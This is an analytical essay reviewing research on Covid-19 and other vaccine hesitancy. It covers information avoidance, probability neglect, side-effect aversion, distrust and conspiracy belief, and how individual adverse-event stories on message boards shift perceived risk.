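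Participants read that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine causes blood clots in 38 people per million and Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, in 98 per million. American surveillance data support neither number. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) reports 54 cases of the clotting syndrome in 14.1 million doses, or 3.8 per million. Even among women in their thirties, the group at highest risk, the rate was 10.6 per million. A later count in *Activation of coagulation and proinflammatory pathways in thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* gives 3.5 per million.

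Estimates for Guillain-Barré syndrome vary more, but all are far below 98. HealthDay's *Potential safety concern for Guillain-Barré syndrome identified for Johnson & Johnson vaccine* (2021) cites 130 reports from about 13 million vaccinations, or 10 per million, and a CDC count from the same summer gives 8.1. In *Reports of Guillain-Barré Syndrome After COVID-19 Vaccination in the United States*, Abara, Gee and colleagues (2023) checked such reports against medical records and could verify only 3.3 per million within three weeks of vaccination.

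These counts depend on somebody filing a report, so they may miss cases. For *Incidence of Guillain-Barré Syndrome After COVID-19 Vaccination in the Vaccine Safety Datalink* (2022), Hanson, Goddard and colleagues avoided that problem by searching the records of health systems that cover about 10 million people. They found 9 cases after 483,053 doses, or 18.6 per million. The upper end of their margin of error was 35.4 per million.

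The study's two figures are close to ten times 3.8 and ten times 10, so a misplaced decimal point may explain both. According to *Thrombotic and Thromboembolic Complications After Vaccination Against COVID-19*, Britain recorded 14.9 clotting cases per million first doses of AstraZeneca, about four times the American rate for Johnson & Johnson. Because of the error, participants read that AstraZeneca was the safer of the two.

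The error has little effect on the psychological findings, because the researchers analysed the same numbers that participants were shown. But the study's table is not a reliable guide to the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

### What people left unread

Deliberate ignorance is choosing not to look at freely available information. The table shows the share of each group's decisions in which members did this.

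| Before deciding, the person | Opponents | Neutral | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| opened no boxes | 18% | 9% | 7% |
| opened some boxes | 35% | 33% | 27% |
| opened every box | 47% | 58% | 66% |
| read a side effect but not its probability | 15% | 13% | 9% |
| read a benefit but not its probability | 8% | 6% | 4% |

Opponents skipped more boxes than the others, even after the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age, education and politics. But opponents still opened every box in almost half of their decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they don't want the information. Some skipping was probably due to fatigue. Participants had to open nearly a hundred boxes to see everything, for a flat fee of £2.50, and the typical participant finished the study in about 12 minutes, although the researchers had allowed up to 20.

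The fourth row is the study's measure of probability neglect. It is narrower than Sunstein's idea because it counts only people who never opened the box and misses anyone who read the probability and then ignored it. On this measure, 47% of opponents neglected a side effect's probability at least once, compared with 40% of neutral people and 31% of supporters.

These gaps were not robust. According to the supplement by Fuławka and colleagues, the data are compatible with no difference between opponents and the rest once the analysis includes people's other characteristics. That adjustment may go too far, since one of those characteristics was the number of Covid-19 vaccinations a person had already had, which is closely tied to attitude. The raw percentages also slightly understate how often opponents read a side effect but skipped its probability, because they include decisions in which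 people opened no boxes at all. Among decisions in which people opened at least one box, the shares are about 18%, 14% and 10%. Opponents looked at less evidence overall, but it is unproven that they are especially prone to reading about a harm and ignoring how rare it is.

### Blood clots and tiredness

People who read about an extreme side effect without opening the box with its probability were much more likely to refuse the vaccine. Someone who learned that AstraZeneca could cause blood clots, but not that this happened to 20 people in a million, usually refused it. For mild side effects, not reading the probability was linked to accepting the vaccine. People who learned that Sinovac could cause tiredness, but not that this affected 82,000 in a million, were much more likely to accept the vaccine than people who had read both.

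Both links held within each of the three groups and in all 31 versions of the analysis. They were stronger than the link between refusal and any demographic characteristic. Skipping the probability of any kind of side effect raised the odds of refusal by only 22% relative to the average decision, presumably because the two opposite patterns partly cancel out.

The result for mild side effects does not fit well with the usual account of probability neglect, in which people treat a possible harm as if it were certain. If people who skipped the box had assumed that Sinovac would definitely tire them, they should have been more reluctant to take it than people who knew the chance was about 8%. They may instead have guessed a moderate probability. Such a guess would be much too high for clots and too low for tiredness, just as people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones.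 On that account, skipping the box matters only because people guess the probabilities poorly.

### A model of the decision

Fuławka and colleagues also wanted to know what people did with the figures they read. They built a model in which three things determine the chance that person *i* accepts vaccine *v*:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_i + β_v + φV)))

The term β_i is the person's general tendency to accept or refuse, whatever the vaccine, and β_v covers the vaccine's country of origin and technology. *V* is the value the person puts on the vaccine's side effects and benefits, and φ sets how much *V* counts. When the three terms add up to zero, the chance of accepting is 50%. It is 95% when they add up to 3 and 5% when they add up to −3.

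To calculate *V*, the researchers needed to know how bad or good each outcome seemed to each person. After making their decisions, participants imagined having each of the 15 side effects and rated, from 1 to 5, the negative emotion they would feel. They also rated the positive emotion they would feel at being fully protected from infection, severe illness and death.

The model then multiplies each side effect's rating by λ and each benefit's rating by 1 − λ, where λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.5 the two sides count equally, and at 0.8 a harm counts four times as much as a benefit with the same rating. The model also replaces each outcome's probability with a decision weight from a curve of the kind prospect theory uses, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ). An outcome the person never read about contributes nothing. If the person read the outcome but not its probability, the weight is 0.5. *V* is the sum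 of the benefits minus the sum of the harms.

The table applies this to AstraZeneca for a person who rates all three side effects 5, the worst score, and all three benefits 4. φ is set to 1 and β_v to 0, and two rows use λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5. The ratings, the γ value and the leanings are invented for illustration.

| How the person weighs the evidence | Harms | Benefits | Chance of accepting, no leaning | Chance of accepting, leaning of −3 |
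|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, true probabilities | 0.00 | 5.22 | 99% | 90% |
| Side-effect aversion, every box read | 0.41 | 1.67 | 78% | 15% |
| Side-effect aversion, probability of clots unread | 2.26 | 1.67 | 36% | 3% |

Leaving one box unopened can turn a likely yes into a likely no. A strong leaning can also outweigh the evidence, as in the bottom two rows, where the averse person with a leaning of −3 would probably refuse whether or not they read about the clots.

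The researchers had first tried a model without the leaning or the effects of country and technology. For most participants it predicted decisions no better than chance.

### Side-effect aversion in all three groups

Everyone showed some side-effect aversion. Among neutral people and supporters, a side effect with the most extreme rating counted about four times as much as an equally extreme benefit. All three groups also chose as if the small probabilities of harm were larger than they were and the large probabilities of protection were smaller. Fuławka and colleagues conclude that these distortions were among the main reasons neutral people and supporters refused vaccines.

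Opponents were, surprisingly, less loss averse on average. But their ratings already tilted against vaccination, because they expected to feel worse about the side effects and less pleased about protection than the other groups did. The groups differed much more in their ratings of the benefits than of the side effects, so opponents' attitudes may come as much from seeing little benefit in a vaccine as from fearing its harms.

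The fourfold figure deserves some caution, because the model leaves out the chance of catching the disease (*q* in the break-even formula) and treats the vaccine's effectiveness as the probability of being protected. If an unvaccinated person has a 50% chance of catching Covid-19 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying if infected, a vaccine that is 92% effective against death prevents 460 deaths per million people, 23 times AstraZeneca's 20 clots per million. The model instead gives protection from death a probability of 92%, 46,000 times the probability of clots.

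A person who calculated correctly would therefore give the benefits much less weight than the model's undistorted benchmark does. In the analysis, this would appear as loss aversion or a distorted view of probability. The emotion ratings may already account for part of this, since people who never expect to catch Covid-19 have little reason to be delighted by protection from it. About half of the participants thought they were unlikely to catch it in future, and some of the side-effect aversion the researchers measured may instead reflect that belief.

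Someone could also refuse one of these vaccines and still be willing to get vaccinated. Sinovac, CanSino and Johnson & Johnson were the least popular in every group, and they offered the weakest protection against infection. An American who could get Pfizer at a pharmacy had no reason to accept Sinovac. Supporters accepted only about five of the eight vaccines on average, and much of their refusal may have come from preferring some vaccines to others.

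### The opponents' leaning to refuse

Among opponents, 62% refused all eight vaccines, compared with 12% of neutral people and 2 of the 462 supporters. In the model, most opponents leaned so strongly toward refusing that a vaccine's properties rarely raised their chance of accepting it above 50%. Supporters leaned toward accepting, but less strongly.

To see whether people used what they had read, Fuławka and colleagues compared the full model with two simpler ones. The first contained only the personal leaning and the effects of country and technology, and the second added people's ratings of the side effects and benefits but left out the probabilities. Each addition improved the predictions considerably for neutral people, but adding the probabilities helped only marginally for opponents. The researchers infer that opponents disregarded probabilities even after opening the boxes, so a clot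 risk of 20 in a million affected them much as a larger one would have.

There is little evidence for that inference. People who refuse all eight vaccines give the same answer every time, so their choices don't show how they would weigh 20 in a million against 50 in a million. The estimates for opponents therefore come mainly from the minority who accepted at least one vaccine, and Fuławka and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are much less certain than those for the other groups.

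The leaning does not explain refusal either. It is a constant in the formula that captures whatever affects a person's answers to all eight vaccines equally. That could be distrust of the health authorities, a belief that Covid-19 is no worse than a cold, confidence in immunity from an earlier infection, or a settled decision that the person no longer wants to discuss. Some of these reasons are mistaken, but others may not be.

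Opponents also preferred some vaccines to others. Almost 30% said they would take Bharat Biotech's Indian vaccine, which had only mild side effects, at lower rates than the common side effects of any other vaccine. Their next favourite was Novavax, while supporters and neutral people preferred Pfizer and Moderna. Neither Bharat Biotech's vaccine nor Novavax had an extreme side effect listed, so opponents may have been avoiding rare, frightening harms. They may also have been avoiding mRNA technology, which had been the subject of many alarming claims. CanSino had no extreme side effect and does not use mRNA, yet it was unpopular with everyone, perhaps because it was Chinese or because it was only 58% effective. The eight vaccines differ in too many ways to separate these explanations.

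### Does skipping evidence cause refusal?

Fuławka and colleagues state that their results are associations, which do not show that opening one more box would change a person's decision. Three features of the data suggest that the decision often shapes what people read.

Supporters who opened no boxes were more likely to accept a vaccine than supporters who opened some. Opponents who opened no boxes almost always refused. Reading nothing therefore cannot by itself cause refusal, since it went with higher acceptance among supporters. Supporters who skip the evidence probably trust the regulators to have checked it.

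Prior knowledge is a less likely reason for skipping. If people had left boxes closed because they already knew the contents, they should have skipped much more often for the vaccines sold in the United States than for the unfamiliar ones. The difference was small: they skipped at least one box in 46% of decisions about the vaccines sold in the United States and 41% of decisions about the others. Still, people could have skipped boxes because they felt fully informed about Covid-19 vaccines in general, even if they knew nothing about CanSino.

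The researchers also raise motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants to reach. Somebody who has publicly opposed vaccination may avoid evidence that would embarrass them. If so, opponents should read about the harms and skip the figures that make the harms look rare. They did skip those figures somewhat more often than supporters did. But they were also more than twice as likely as supporters to open nothing at all, whereas a person looking for arguments against vaccination would have opened the side effects. Their reading looks more like a lack of interest than a selective search, though the published figures do not show which boxes the opponents opened first.

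A steady attitude to vaccines cannot fully explain the link between unread probabilities and decisions, because the link remained after the analysis allowed for each person's overall tendency to refuse. But people can also make up their minds partway through reading about a single vaccine. Someone might see "blood clots" and refuse AstraZeneca, then see "tiredness" under Sinovac and accept it, without reading the probability in either case because they had already decided. This would produce the pattern the researchers found, for both extreme and mild side effects, even if nobody guessed the probabilities badly.

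An experiment could remove the probability boxes at random for half of the decisions to show whether not seeing the probabilities leads people to refuse vaccines. If more people refused AstraZeneca when they could not look up the risk of clots, the missing figure would be a cause. Fuławka and colleagues propose interactive simulations, which make the probabilities hard to skip, but these would also change how the information is presented.

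Stopping early is often reasonable, because information is worth having only if it could change the decision. A person who can have Pfizer gains nothing from learning how rare AstraZeneca's clots are. Stopping early is harder to defend when someone refuses every vaccine because of harms whose frequency they never looked up. Opening the box takes a second, and the worked example suggests that the frequency shown there could change the answer of someone without a strong leaning.

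### Distrust and conspiracy belief

If the opponents lean towards refusal because of distrust, their decisions may have little to do with weighing risks. Zilinsky and Theocharis (2025) examined this in *Conspiracism and government distrust predict COVID-19 vaccine refusal*, using a survey of 19,037 people in the United States, Brazil and 17 European countries. By the time of the survey, in April and May 2022, most respondents had already had several chances to be vaccinated. About 14% said outright that they would not get a Covid-19 vaccine.

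Respondents said how much they trusted the government to do what is right and how much they agreed with four statements about hidden power, such as that "plots hatched in secret places" control much of our lives. They also rated how much they enjoyed thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. To test their curiosity about facts, respondents were given the option to read fact-checks of up to ten claims about the war in Ukraine.

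After allowing for all of these, as well as age, education, politics and media habits, Zilinsky and Theocharis estimated that a person at the top of the conspiracy scale was 16 percentage points more likely to refuse than a person at the bottom. The estimated chance of refusal was 14.3% for people with the least trust in government and 5.1% for those with the most, a gap of 9 points (the paper's text gives 11). Need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking, made a difference of 1.6 points, and an appetite for fact-checks made hardly any, so refusers do not seem to be people who dislike thinking.

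The link between conspiracy belief and refusal was strongest in Greece, Poland and Romania, and weak or absent in Belgium, Brazil, Denmark and Italy. In Brazil the president had spread doubts about the vaccines, so distrust of the establishment did not clearly lead people to refuse them.

Distrust is also a poor guide to what any one person will do. If you picked one refuser and one other respondent at random, a statistical model with every variable would give the refuser the higher risk of refusal 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model with only trust or only conspiracy belief would do so about 65% of the time. Zilinsky and Theocharis show that a cut-off chosen to balance missed refusers against false alarms would identify 78% of refusers but also wrongly flag 36% of everyone else. Because refusers are a minority, about three in four people flagged would not be refusers.

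These data are also correlational, and refusing vaccination could have lowered people's trust in government rather than the other way round. Many governments had required vaccination for work or travel during the previous year, and someone who lost a job for refusing might trust the government less afterwards. The conspiracy scale also includes the statement that even in a democracy "a few people will always run things anyway", which many political scientists and cynics would accept without believing in any plot.

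Better evidence that distrust can cause refusal comes from Pakistan. In 2011 Pakistanis learned that American intelligence had used a vaccination campaign as cover for an operation. Zilinsky and Theocharis recount that vaccine acceptance then fell sharply, violence against health workers surged and polio eventually came back. Neither the vaccines nor people's way of handling small probabilities had changed.

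### Distrust inside the risk model

Distrust and distorted weighing are compatible explanations, because distrust can form part of the personal leaning in Fuławka and colleagues' model and can also make people replace the official figures with their own. A participant who assumes that every vaccine carries the same substantial risk of serious injury, regardless of the stated figures, would make the same choices as one who reads the probabilities and neglects them. The instructions asked people to take the figures as applying to them, but people cannot believe a figure just because they are asked to.

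The researchers did not measure trust, so they could not check whether it explains the leaning. The survey by Zilinsky and Theocharis measured trust but did not ask how people weighed side effects. In a study that measured both, the personal leaning should shrink once the model accounted for each person's trust. If it did not, something else would have to explain it.

The philosopher Maya Goldenberg makes a stronger claim for trust in her book *Vaccine Hesitancy* (2021), arguing that hesitancy mostly reflects poor trust in scientific and medical institutions. She thinks some of that distrust has reasonable grounds, such as racism in medicine and commercial influence on drug research. In her view, scientists and officials usually blame the public's ignorance, cognitive bias or hostility to expertise instead. If she is right, correcting people's reasoning would not address the main cause of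 hesitancy.

Her argument is strong here because almost nobody can personally check a side-effect rate. People who accept or refuse a vaccine without reading about it are both relying on a judgement about other people. Calling only the opponent's shortcut a bias assumes that the supporter's trust is warranted. Trust can be misplaced even in small matters. Participants read that the numbers came from official sources, but two of the Johnson & Johnson figures were several times too high.

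Judgements about whom to trust can be better or worse. Someone may have good reason to distrust drug companies and still be mistaken about a vaccine that researchers in several countries, with different funders, have studied. American officials published the clotting cases after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine and warned the public, which counts against the belief that they conceal injuries. A person who remains distrustful despite all such evidence has a reasoning problem, though it is about sources rather than probabilities.

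Goldenberg's account fits the opponents who turned down every vaccine, but not the neutral participants, who on average accepted only three of the eight. The neutral participants read most of the evidence and responded to the probabilities more than anyone else, so they seem to have believed the figures well enough to use them. More plausible reasons for their refusals are aversion to side effects, a low estimate of their own risk from Covid-19, or a preference for a better vaccine.

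The two accounts also differ on how much the source of the figures matters. If distrust is the obstacle, an opponent should respond to a clot rate of 20 in a million when it comes from a doctor or friend they trust. If the obstacle is side-effect aversion, the source should make little difference. Fuławka and colleagues gave every participant the same official figures, so their data cannot distinguish between the two accounts.

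## Posts on a message board: what individual stories do to judged risk

The participants in Fuławka and colleagues' study saw only official figures. Parents usually also hear about particular children, from friends or online, and one child's bad reaction may influence them more than a percentage. Narrative bias is the influence of individual stories on people's judgement when they also have reliable statistics. The psychologist Cornelia Betsch and her colleagues have measured it with an invented vaccine and a simulated message board. Participants have no existing opinion of an invented vaccine, so the researchers can isolate the effect of the posts.

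### Stories and summaries of the same cases

Betsch, Ulshöfer and colleagues (2011), in *The Influence of Narrative v. Statistical Information on Perceiving Vaccination Risks*, showed people ten posts, of which one, two or four described an adverse event after vaccination. The more adverse-event posts people read, the riskier they thought the vaccine was and the less willing they were to have it. Only about 60 people took part, judging by the test results quoted in a later review, *Risks and Benefits of Web-Based Patient Narratives*. In a second experiment, the official rate of adverse events was 20% or 40%, and two or four of the ten posts described one. Doubling the number of these posts had more influence than doubling the official rate.

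Posts contain evidence, so they may influence readers for reasons other than their story form. Betsch, Renkewitz and Haase (2013), in *Effect of narrative reports about vaccine adverse events and bias-awareness disclaimers*, separated the effect of the evidence from that of the story form. In their online experiment with 458 people, 1, 7 or 17 of 20 patients had suffered an adverse event. Some participants read the patients' own reports, some read summary statistics and some read both. The summary changed perceived risk least, and the combination changed it most. Betsch's (2017) slides for a talk, *What drives the biasing influence of narrative information on risk perceptions*, report the effect as a correlation of 0.27 for the summary, 0.44 for the stories and 0.48 for both. The summary showed how common adverse events were as well as the stories did, so something other than the count made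 the stories more persuasive.

### What 20 posts should change

One post describes one person, while a statistic may describe thousands. In the dissertation *Measurement in Research on Perceptions of Probability and Risk*, which includes two of the studies, Haase (2017) calls the influence of stories a bias because people fail to weight each source by its sample size.

Suppose a study of 1,000 people found adverse events in 200 of them, a rate of 20%. On a message board, 8 of 20 people report one. Pooling all 1,020 people gives

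(200 + 8) / (1,000 + 20) = 20.4%.

If the study had covered only 100 people, the pooled estimate would be 23.3%, and with 10,000 people it would be 20.04%. A person whose estimate of the risk rises from 20% to 30% after reading the board has given the posts as much weight as the study.

Pooling assumes that the posts are a fair sample of vaccinated people, which gives them too much weight. Betsch's slides note that the internet has hardly any reports of vaccinations without side effects. If people who had an adverse event are 2.7 times as likely to post as people who did not, about 40% of the posts will report an adverse event when the true rate is 20%. A reader who knows this has no reason to change their estimate from 20% after seeing such a board.

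### Percentages and perceived risk

The fullest test is in *The narrative bias revisited* (Betsch, Haase and colleagues, 2015). In its first experiment, 277 students in Erfurt read about "dysomeria", a fictitious severe disease, and a recommended vaccine. The official rate of adverse events was either 5% or 40%, illustrated by a grid of 100 symbols. The students then read 20 posts, one to a page, of which either one or eight described an adverse event. In one post, Julie felt dizzy for days and could hardly ride her bike, while in another Sarah had no problems and went straight to the gym.

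The students judged the vaccine in three ways. They estimated the probability of an adverse event as a percentage, rated the same probability on a seven-point scale of words from "almost zero" to "almost certain", and marked how risky the vaccine was on a line from "not risky at all" to "very risky". The order of the questions varied, and the main analysis used only each student's first answer, which left about 90 students per question.

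The table gives the influence of the statistic and of the posts as standardised coefficients (β), which measure how far answers moved for a one-standard-deviation change in each. The coefficients are directly comparable because the statistic and the share of bad posts took the same two values, 5% and 40%. The last column converts them into an implied sample size for the statistic. If students pooled the evidence, weighting each source by the number of people in it, they must have treated the statistic as if it came from 20 × β(statistic) / β(posts) people.

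| Answer | β for the statistic | β for the posts | People the statistic seemed to represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage estimate | 0.81 | 0.15 | 108 |
| Probability in words | 0.56 | 0.16 (not significant) | 70 |
| Perceived risk, asked first | 0.29 | 0.43 | 13 |
| Perceived risk, asked after the probability questions | 0.51 | 0.16 | 64 |

The percentage estimates mostly followed the statistic. If the official rate was based on thousands of people, the posts still moved the estimates more than they should have, but Betsch and colleagues do not mention a sample size in their description of the materials. A student who took the grid of 100 symbols to mean 100 patients would have given the 20 posts almost exactly the weight that the estimates imply. The match may be a coincidence, since the coefficients are imprecise, but it makes the percentage estimates poor evidence of faulty reasoning.

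Perceived risk followed the posts more than the statistic. The figure of 13 people is hard to justify, although it is only a rough comparison because a risk rating is not a probability. Differences in how severe the adverse events seemed do not explain the posts' influence, which stayed the same when the researchers controlled for each student's severity rating. When they controlled for the students' probability estimates, the posts still affected perceived risk but the statistic no longer did.

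The students' probability estimates may not reflect what they believed. About 96% could repeat the official rate afterwards, and a question that asks for a percentage may just prompt them to repeat the one they read. Perceived risk was also easy to shift. When students estimated the probability before they rated the risk, the influence of the posts fell by more than half and the statistic's rose (last row of the table). A doctor who asks "how likely do you think that is?" before "how worried are you?" might therefore get a calmer answer to the second question, though the experiment involved no doctors or real injections.

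### Whether bad stories count for more than good ones

Betsch and colleagues reported that bad stories raised perceived risk more than good ones lowered it, although both shifted percentage estimates equally. Eight bad posts raised perceived risk considerably when the official rate was 5%, but seeing only one bad post among 20 lowered it much less when the official rate was 40%. The researchers call this a negativity bias, meaning that people give signs of danger more weight than signs of safety.

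The evidence that the posts had a different effect at the two rates is weaker than the paper's wording suggests. The correlation between bad posts and perceived risk was 0.66 at the 5% rate and 0.29 at the 40% rate, a large difference. But the regression's direct test for a different effect was not significant (p = 0.14), with about 47 students at each rate. The reassuring board also contained one bad post, which described what an adverse event was like.

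A later study, *Impact of disease risk on the narrative bias in vaccination risk perceptions* (2020), found the opposite. Haase, Schmid and Betsch told 564 people that the official rate of side effects was 20% and showed them a message board on which 5%, 20% or 35% of the posts reported side effects. Compared with the 20% board, the 35% board raised perceived risk and the 5% board lowered it, and people's intentions to vaccinate changed accordingly. The researchers concluded that stories can shift perceived risk in either direction and advised health agencies to publish many examples of uneventful vaccinations. This study is the better test because it had more participants and its 5% and 35% boards were equally far from the official rate.

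Betsch and colleagues suggest that a negativity bias could be sensible, since overlooking a danger may do more harm than missing a benefit. This argument is weak for vaccines, because the missed benefit is protection from another danger. There is also a reason for the opposite bias. If people with bad reactions post more often than others, readers should expect many reports of bad reactions even to a fairly safe vaccine. They can therefore learn more from a board with hardly any such reports, which is strong evidence of safety, than from a board full of them.

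### Eight bad posts out of 20 or four out of 10

The second experiment in the 2015 paper tested how people judge risk from a set of posts. They might count the bad ones. Natalie Obrecht and colleagues had proposed in 2009 that people give every item of information equal weight, so a statistic has no more influence than a single story. Ratio bias, or neglect of the denominator, also predicts that eight bad posts will frighten people more than four.

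Betsch and colleagues recruited 464 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The official rate was always 20%. Participants read either 10 or 20 posts, of which 10%, 20% or 40% were bad, so that four bad posts out of 10 could be compared with eight out of 20. A larger share of bad posts raised perceived risk (β = 0.38). The number of posts had no significant effect (β = −0.07), although people spent twice as long reading 20 posts as reading 10.

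People therefore seem to form an impression of how often things go wrong on the board and compare it with the official rate, with little regard for how many people each figure is based on. This mistake is milder in one respect than counting bad stories, because a person who hears ten times as many stories, in the same mix of good and bad, will be no more frightened. But judging by the proportion of bad stories does not protect someone who hears only the bad ones.

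The result also seems to conflict with the British survey by Cantarella and colleagues, in which people reacted to the number of side effects. Betsch and colleagues mention research in which ratio bias appeared only when people could compare the options side by side. Cantarella and colleagues showed every participant 16 versions, whereas each person in the message-board experiment saw one board, which is closer to the situation of a parent weighing up one vaccine.

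A weakness of experiments like these is that people may use the posts because they assume a researcher would not show them anything irrelevant. Betsch and colleagues tested this with two extra groups. In one, people could choose whether to read the posts, and 43 of 55 (78%) did. The posts affected their perceived risk about as strongly as they affected people who had to read them (correlations of 0.39 and 0.44). The other group saw the statistic after the posts instead of before, so that the posts were not the last thing they read, and the effect remained. Betsch and colleagues acknowledge that the researcher still supplied the posts in both cases. The groups were also small, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

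Although they already had the official rate, 78% wanted to read the posts. Unlike a rate, posts describe what an adverse event is like and how long it lasts. Research on risky choices that Betsch and colleagues cite suggests that people often care more about what could happen than about how likely it is. Similarly, some participants in Fuławka and colleagues' study opened the box with a side effect but not the one with its probability.

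### Perceived risk and the intention to vaccinate

The difference between the two kinds of answer matters because the intention to be vaccinated was more closely related to perceived risk than to the percentage estimate. In the second experiment, intention correlated with perceived risk (−0.41) but not with the percentage estimate (0.01). In the first, it correlated with both (−0.43 for perceived risk and −0.22 for the percentage estimate), but the percentage estimate did not improve the prediction once the analysis included perceived risk.

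The figure of 0.01 does not show that probability is irrelevant to people's decisions, because everyone in the second experiment had read the same official rate of 20%, and 92% remembered it. Their percentage estimates had little reason to differ, and estimates that hardly differ cannot predict people's choices. In the first experiment, where the official rate varied, the estimates had some predictive power. The question about perceived risk would probably predict better anyway, because it also takes in severity and dread. But it explained only about 19% of the variation in intentions, and those intentions concerned a vaccine nobody could get.

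### When giving stories weight is reasonable

The pooled estimate relies on the official rate being accurate, so a parent who doubts that rate can learn more from other people's experiences. Suppose a parent is 90% sure that the official rate of 20% is right but thinks there is a 10% chance that officials have missed or hidden half the cases, so that the true rate is 40%. Before reading any posts, this parent's best estimate is 22%. Eight bad posts out of 20 are about eight times as likely if the true rate is 40% as they are if it is 20%. The parent's suspicion should therefore rise from 10% to about 47%, and the estimate to about 29%. That is a rise of about seven percentage points, compared with a shift of less than half a point in the pooled estimate.

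The calculation depends on who posts. Suppose the same person also believes that people with adverse events are 2.7 times as likely to write about them. An honest 20% rate would then produce about eight bad posts out of 20, and a hidden 40% rate about 13. Seeing only eight should reduce this person's suspicion to about 1%. Distrust of officials justifies a large response to bad stories only if the person also trusts the message board to be a fair sample. The people who are most suspicious of health agencies do not always examine their other sources as closely.

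Haase, Betsch and Renkewitz (2015), in *Source credibility and the biasing effect of narrative information*, tested whether people take a source's trustworthiness into account. They gave 265 people an official harm rate of 20% and 20 posts, of which 7 or 17 reported harm. Some participants read that two national scientific bodies had found the methods behind the statistic exemplary, others read that the same bodies had found them poor, and the rest read nothing about the methods. The posts came either from a neutral health forum or from a site called "vaccination-harms.de", which said it aimed to collect as many cases of harm as possible.

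Going from 7 bad posts to 17 had a similar effect on perceived risk whatever the source of the posts or the quality of the statistic. Participants did notice the source, since posts from the anti-vaccination site led to lower perceived risk overall. But people who learn that a site collects only cases of harm should ignore how many it has, and people who learn that the data are unreliable should rely more on the posts. The similar effects suggest that ordinary distrust of the figures is not what gives stories their influence. However, the experiment had only about 22 people in each of its 12 conditions, so it could have detected only large differences. Participants also just read a sentence about poor methods, which is very different from believing for years that the authorities lie.

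Another defence of listening to people is the "costly information" hypothesis, which Betsch's slides mention. It comes from research on animals and holds that learning from others makes sense when finding out for oneself is difficult or dangerous. Minnows, for example, learn from others when they face predators. Parents cannot vaccinate a child as an experiment, so other parents' experience is a natural substitute, and it may be the best evidence available where no official figures exist. But this does not mean that the experience of 20 strangers should outweigh a study of thousands of people.

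### Emotion, numeracy and the threat of the disease

In the 2011 study, emotional posts raised perceived risk more than unemotional ones, but adding detail made no difference. According to Betsch's slides, this difference between emotional and unemotional posts was about the same however many bad posts there were. Emotion therefore seems to add to the effect of the share of bad posts without causing it, and the 2015 experiments found a strong effect with posts that were only moderately emotional. The slides also describe a study, unpublished at the time, in which people judged a vaccine riskier when the harmed patients belonged to their own social group.

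Being good with numbers helps people resist the influence of individual stories less than one might hope, and the studies disagree about how. In the first 2015 experiment, the posts did not affect the percentage estimates of students who said they were comfortable with numbers, but they influenced these students' ratings of perceived risk as much as anyone else's. The second experiment used a short mathematics test, and the posts had less effect on the perceived risk of high scorers. In the 2013 study, more numerate people responded more strongly to all the information, including the stories. Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies measured numeracy, since confidence with numbers is only loosely related to skill with them. A warning about the bias reduced the influence of the reports in the 2013 study.

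Haase, Schmid and Betsch (2020) varied how likely infection was and how severe the disease was, and measured how susceptible people felt. None of these changed the effect of the posts. For perceived risk, this is what one would expect of a careful reader, because a vaccine's side effects are equally common however dangerous the disease is. But by the break-even formula, a small rise in the vaccine's estimated risk should affect the decision less when the disease is more dangerous, so a careful reader's intentions should have depended less on the posts when infection was likely and the disease severe.

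None of these studies shows that vaccine sceptics are more easily swayed by stories than other people. Sceptics may just see more stories of harm. Betsch's slides cite a 2009 study in which parents who already saw vaccination as risky searched more often for accounts of adverse events. If everyone responds to the share of bad stories they have seen, this searching alone would widen the gap between sceptics' fears and other people's.

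### Stories about harms in the millionths

The message-board experiments are limited mainly by the harms they used, which were mostly mild, such as fever, rash or dizziness, and had official rates of 5% to 40%. The harms that frighten parents are severe and may happen once in a million doses. At such rates, hearing about one more case can double even the pooled estimate, from one to two in a million, which is a large proportional change but a tiny absolute one. Doubling the estimate is also often a mistake, because the case in the story is probably already in the official count.

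In *Can the vaccine adverse event reporting system be used to increase vaccine acceptance*, Scherer, Shaffer and colleagues (2016) ran a test with a real vaccine and harms about this rare. The American reporting system, VAERS, accepts reports from anyone who suspects that a vaccine caused an illness, so a report doesn't prove that the vaccine was the cause. The researchers hoped that openness about the reports would build trust. According to the Communication Initiative's summary of the paper, 1,259 adults read the official leaflet on the HPV vaccine. One group also learned that about 10 million doses in 2013 had led to reports of 24 people disabled and 7 possibly killed, or about 3 per million. Another group learned this and then read the 31 reports.

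| What people read | Would vaccinate a 12-year-old |
|---|---|
| Leaflet only | 73% |
| Leaflet and summary of the reports | 78% |
| Leaflet, summary and all 31 reports | 61% |

The summary's counts already included the 31 reported cases, so reading the reports should not have changed anyone's estimate of how often such events happen. Willingness to vaccinate was still 17 points lower than with the summary alone, and trust in the CDC also fell. Yet the most common view among those who read the reports, held by 40.5%, was that the vaccine had caused none of the seven deaths. Only 2.2% thought it had caused them all.

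Scherer and colleagues considered three explanations: that people read the reports as confirming what they already believed, that the reports made the harms more vivid, and that their medical jargon made people less certain. If the first were right, the reports should have had a greater effect on people with negative views, and they did not. However, in an earlier conference abstract on the project, *Increasing Vaccine Acceptance*, Scherer, Shaffer and colleagues (2015) reported that people with negative attitudes were more likely to think the vaccine had caused the events (a correlation of 0.39 in strength). Vividness fits Sunstein's account of probability neglect. But 31 reports of death and disability, with no accounts of uneventful injections, are far more one-sided than the message boards were, and the study does not show how much of the effect one or two reports would have had.

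A single story may have very little effect on opinions about a familiar vaccine. In *The effects of scientific messages and narratives about vaccination*, Kuru, Stecula and colleagues (2021) showed a nationally representative sample of 2,345 Americans short videos edited from television news. In one, a mother said that the MMR vaccine had harmed her first child and that she would not vaccinate her second. Compared with a video about aspirin, her story did not significantly change how risky people thought the vaccine was or whether they would encourage other parents to use it. An expert's account of the vaccine's safety lowered perceived risk by 0.17 points on a scale from 1 to 4.25. Seeing the mother's story first may have weakened this effect, but the evidence was inconsistent across outcomes.

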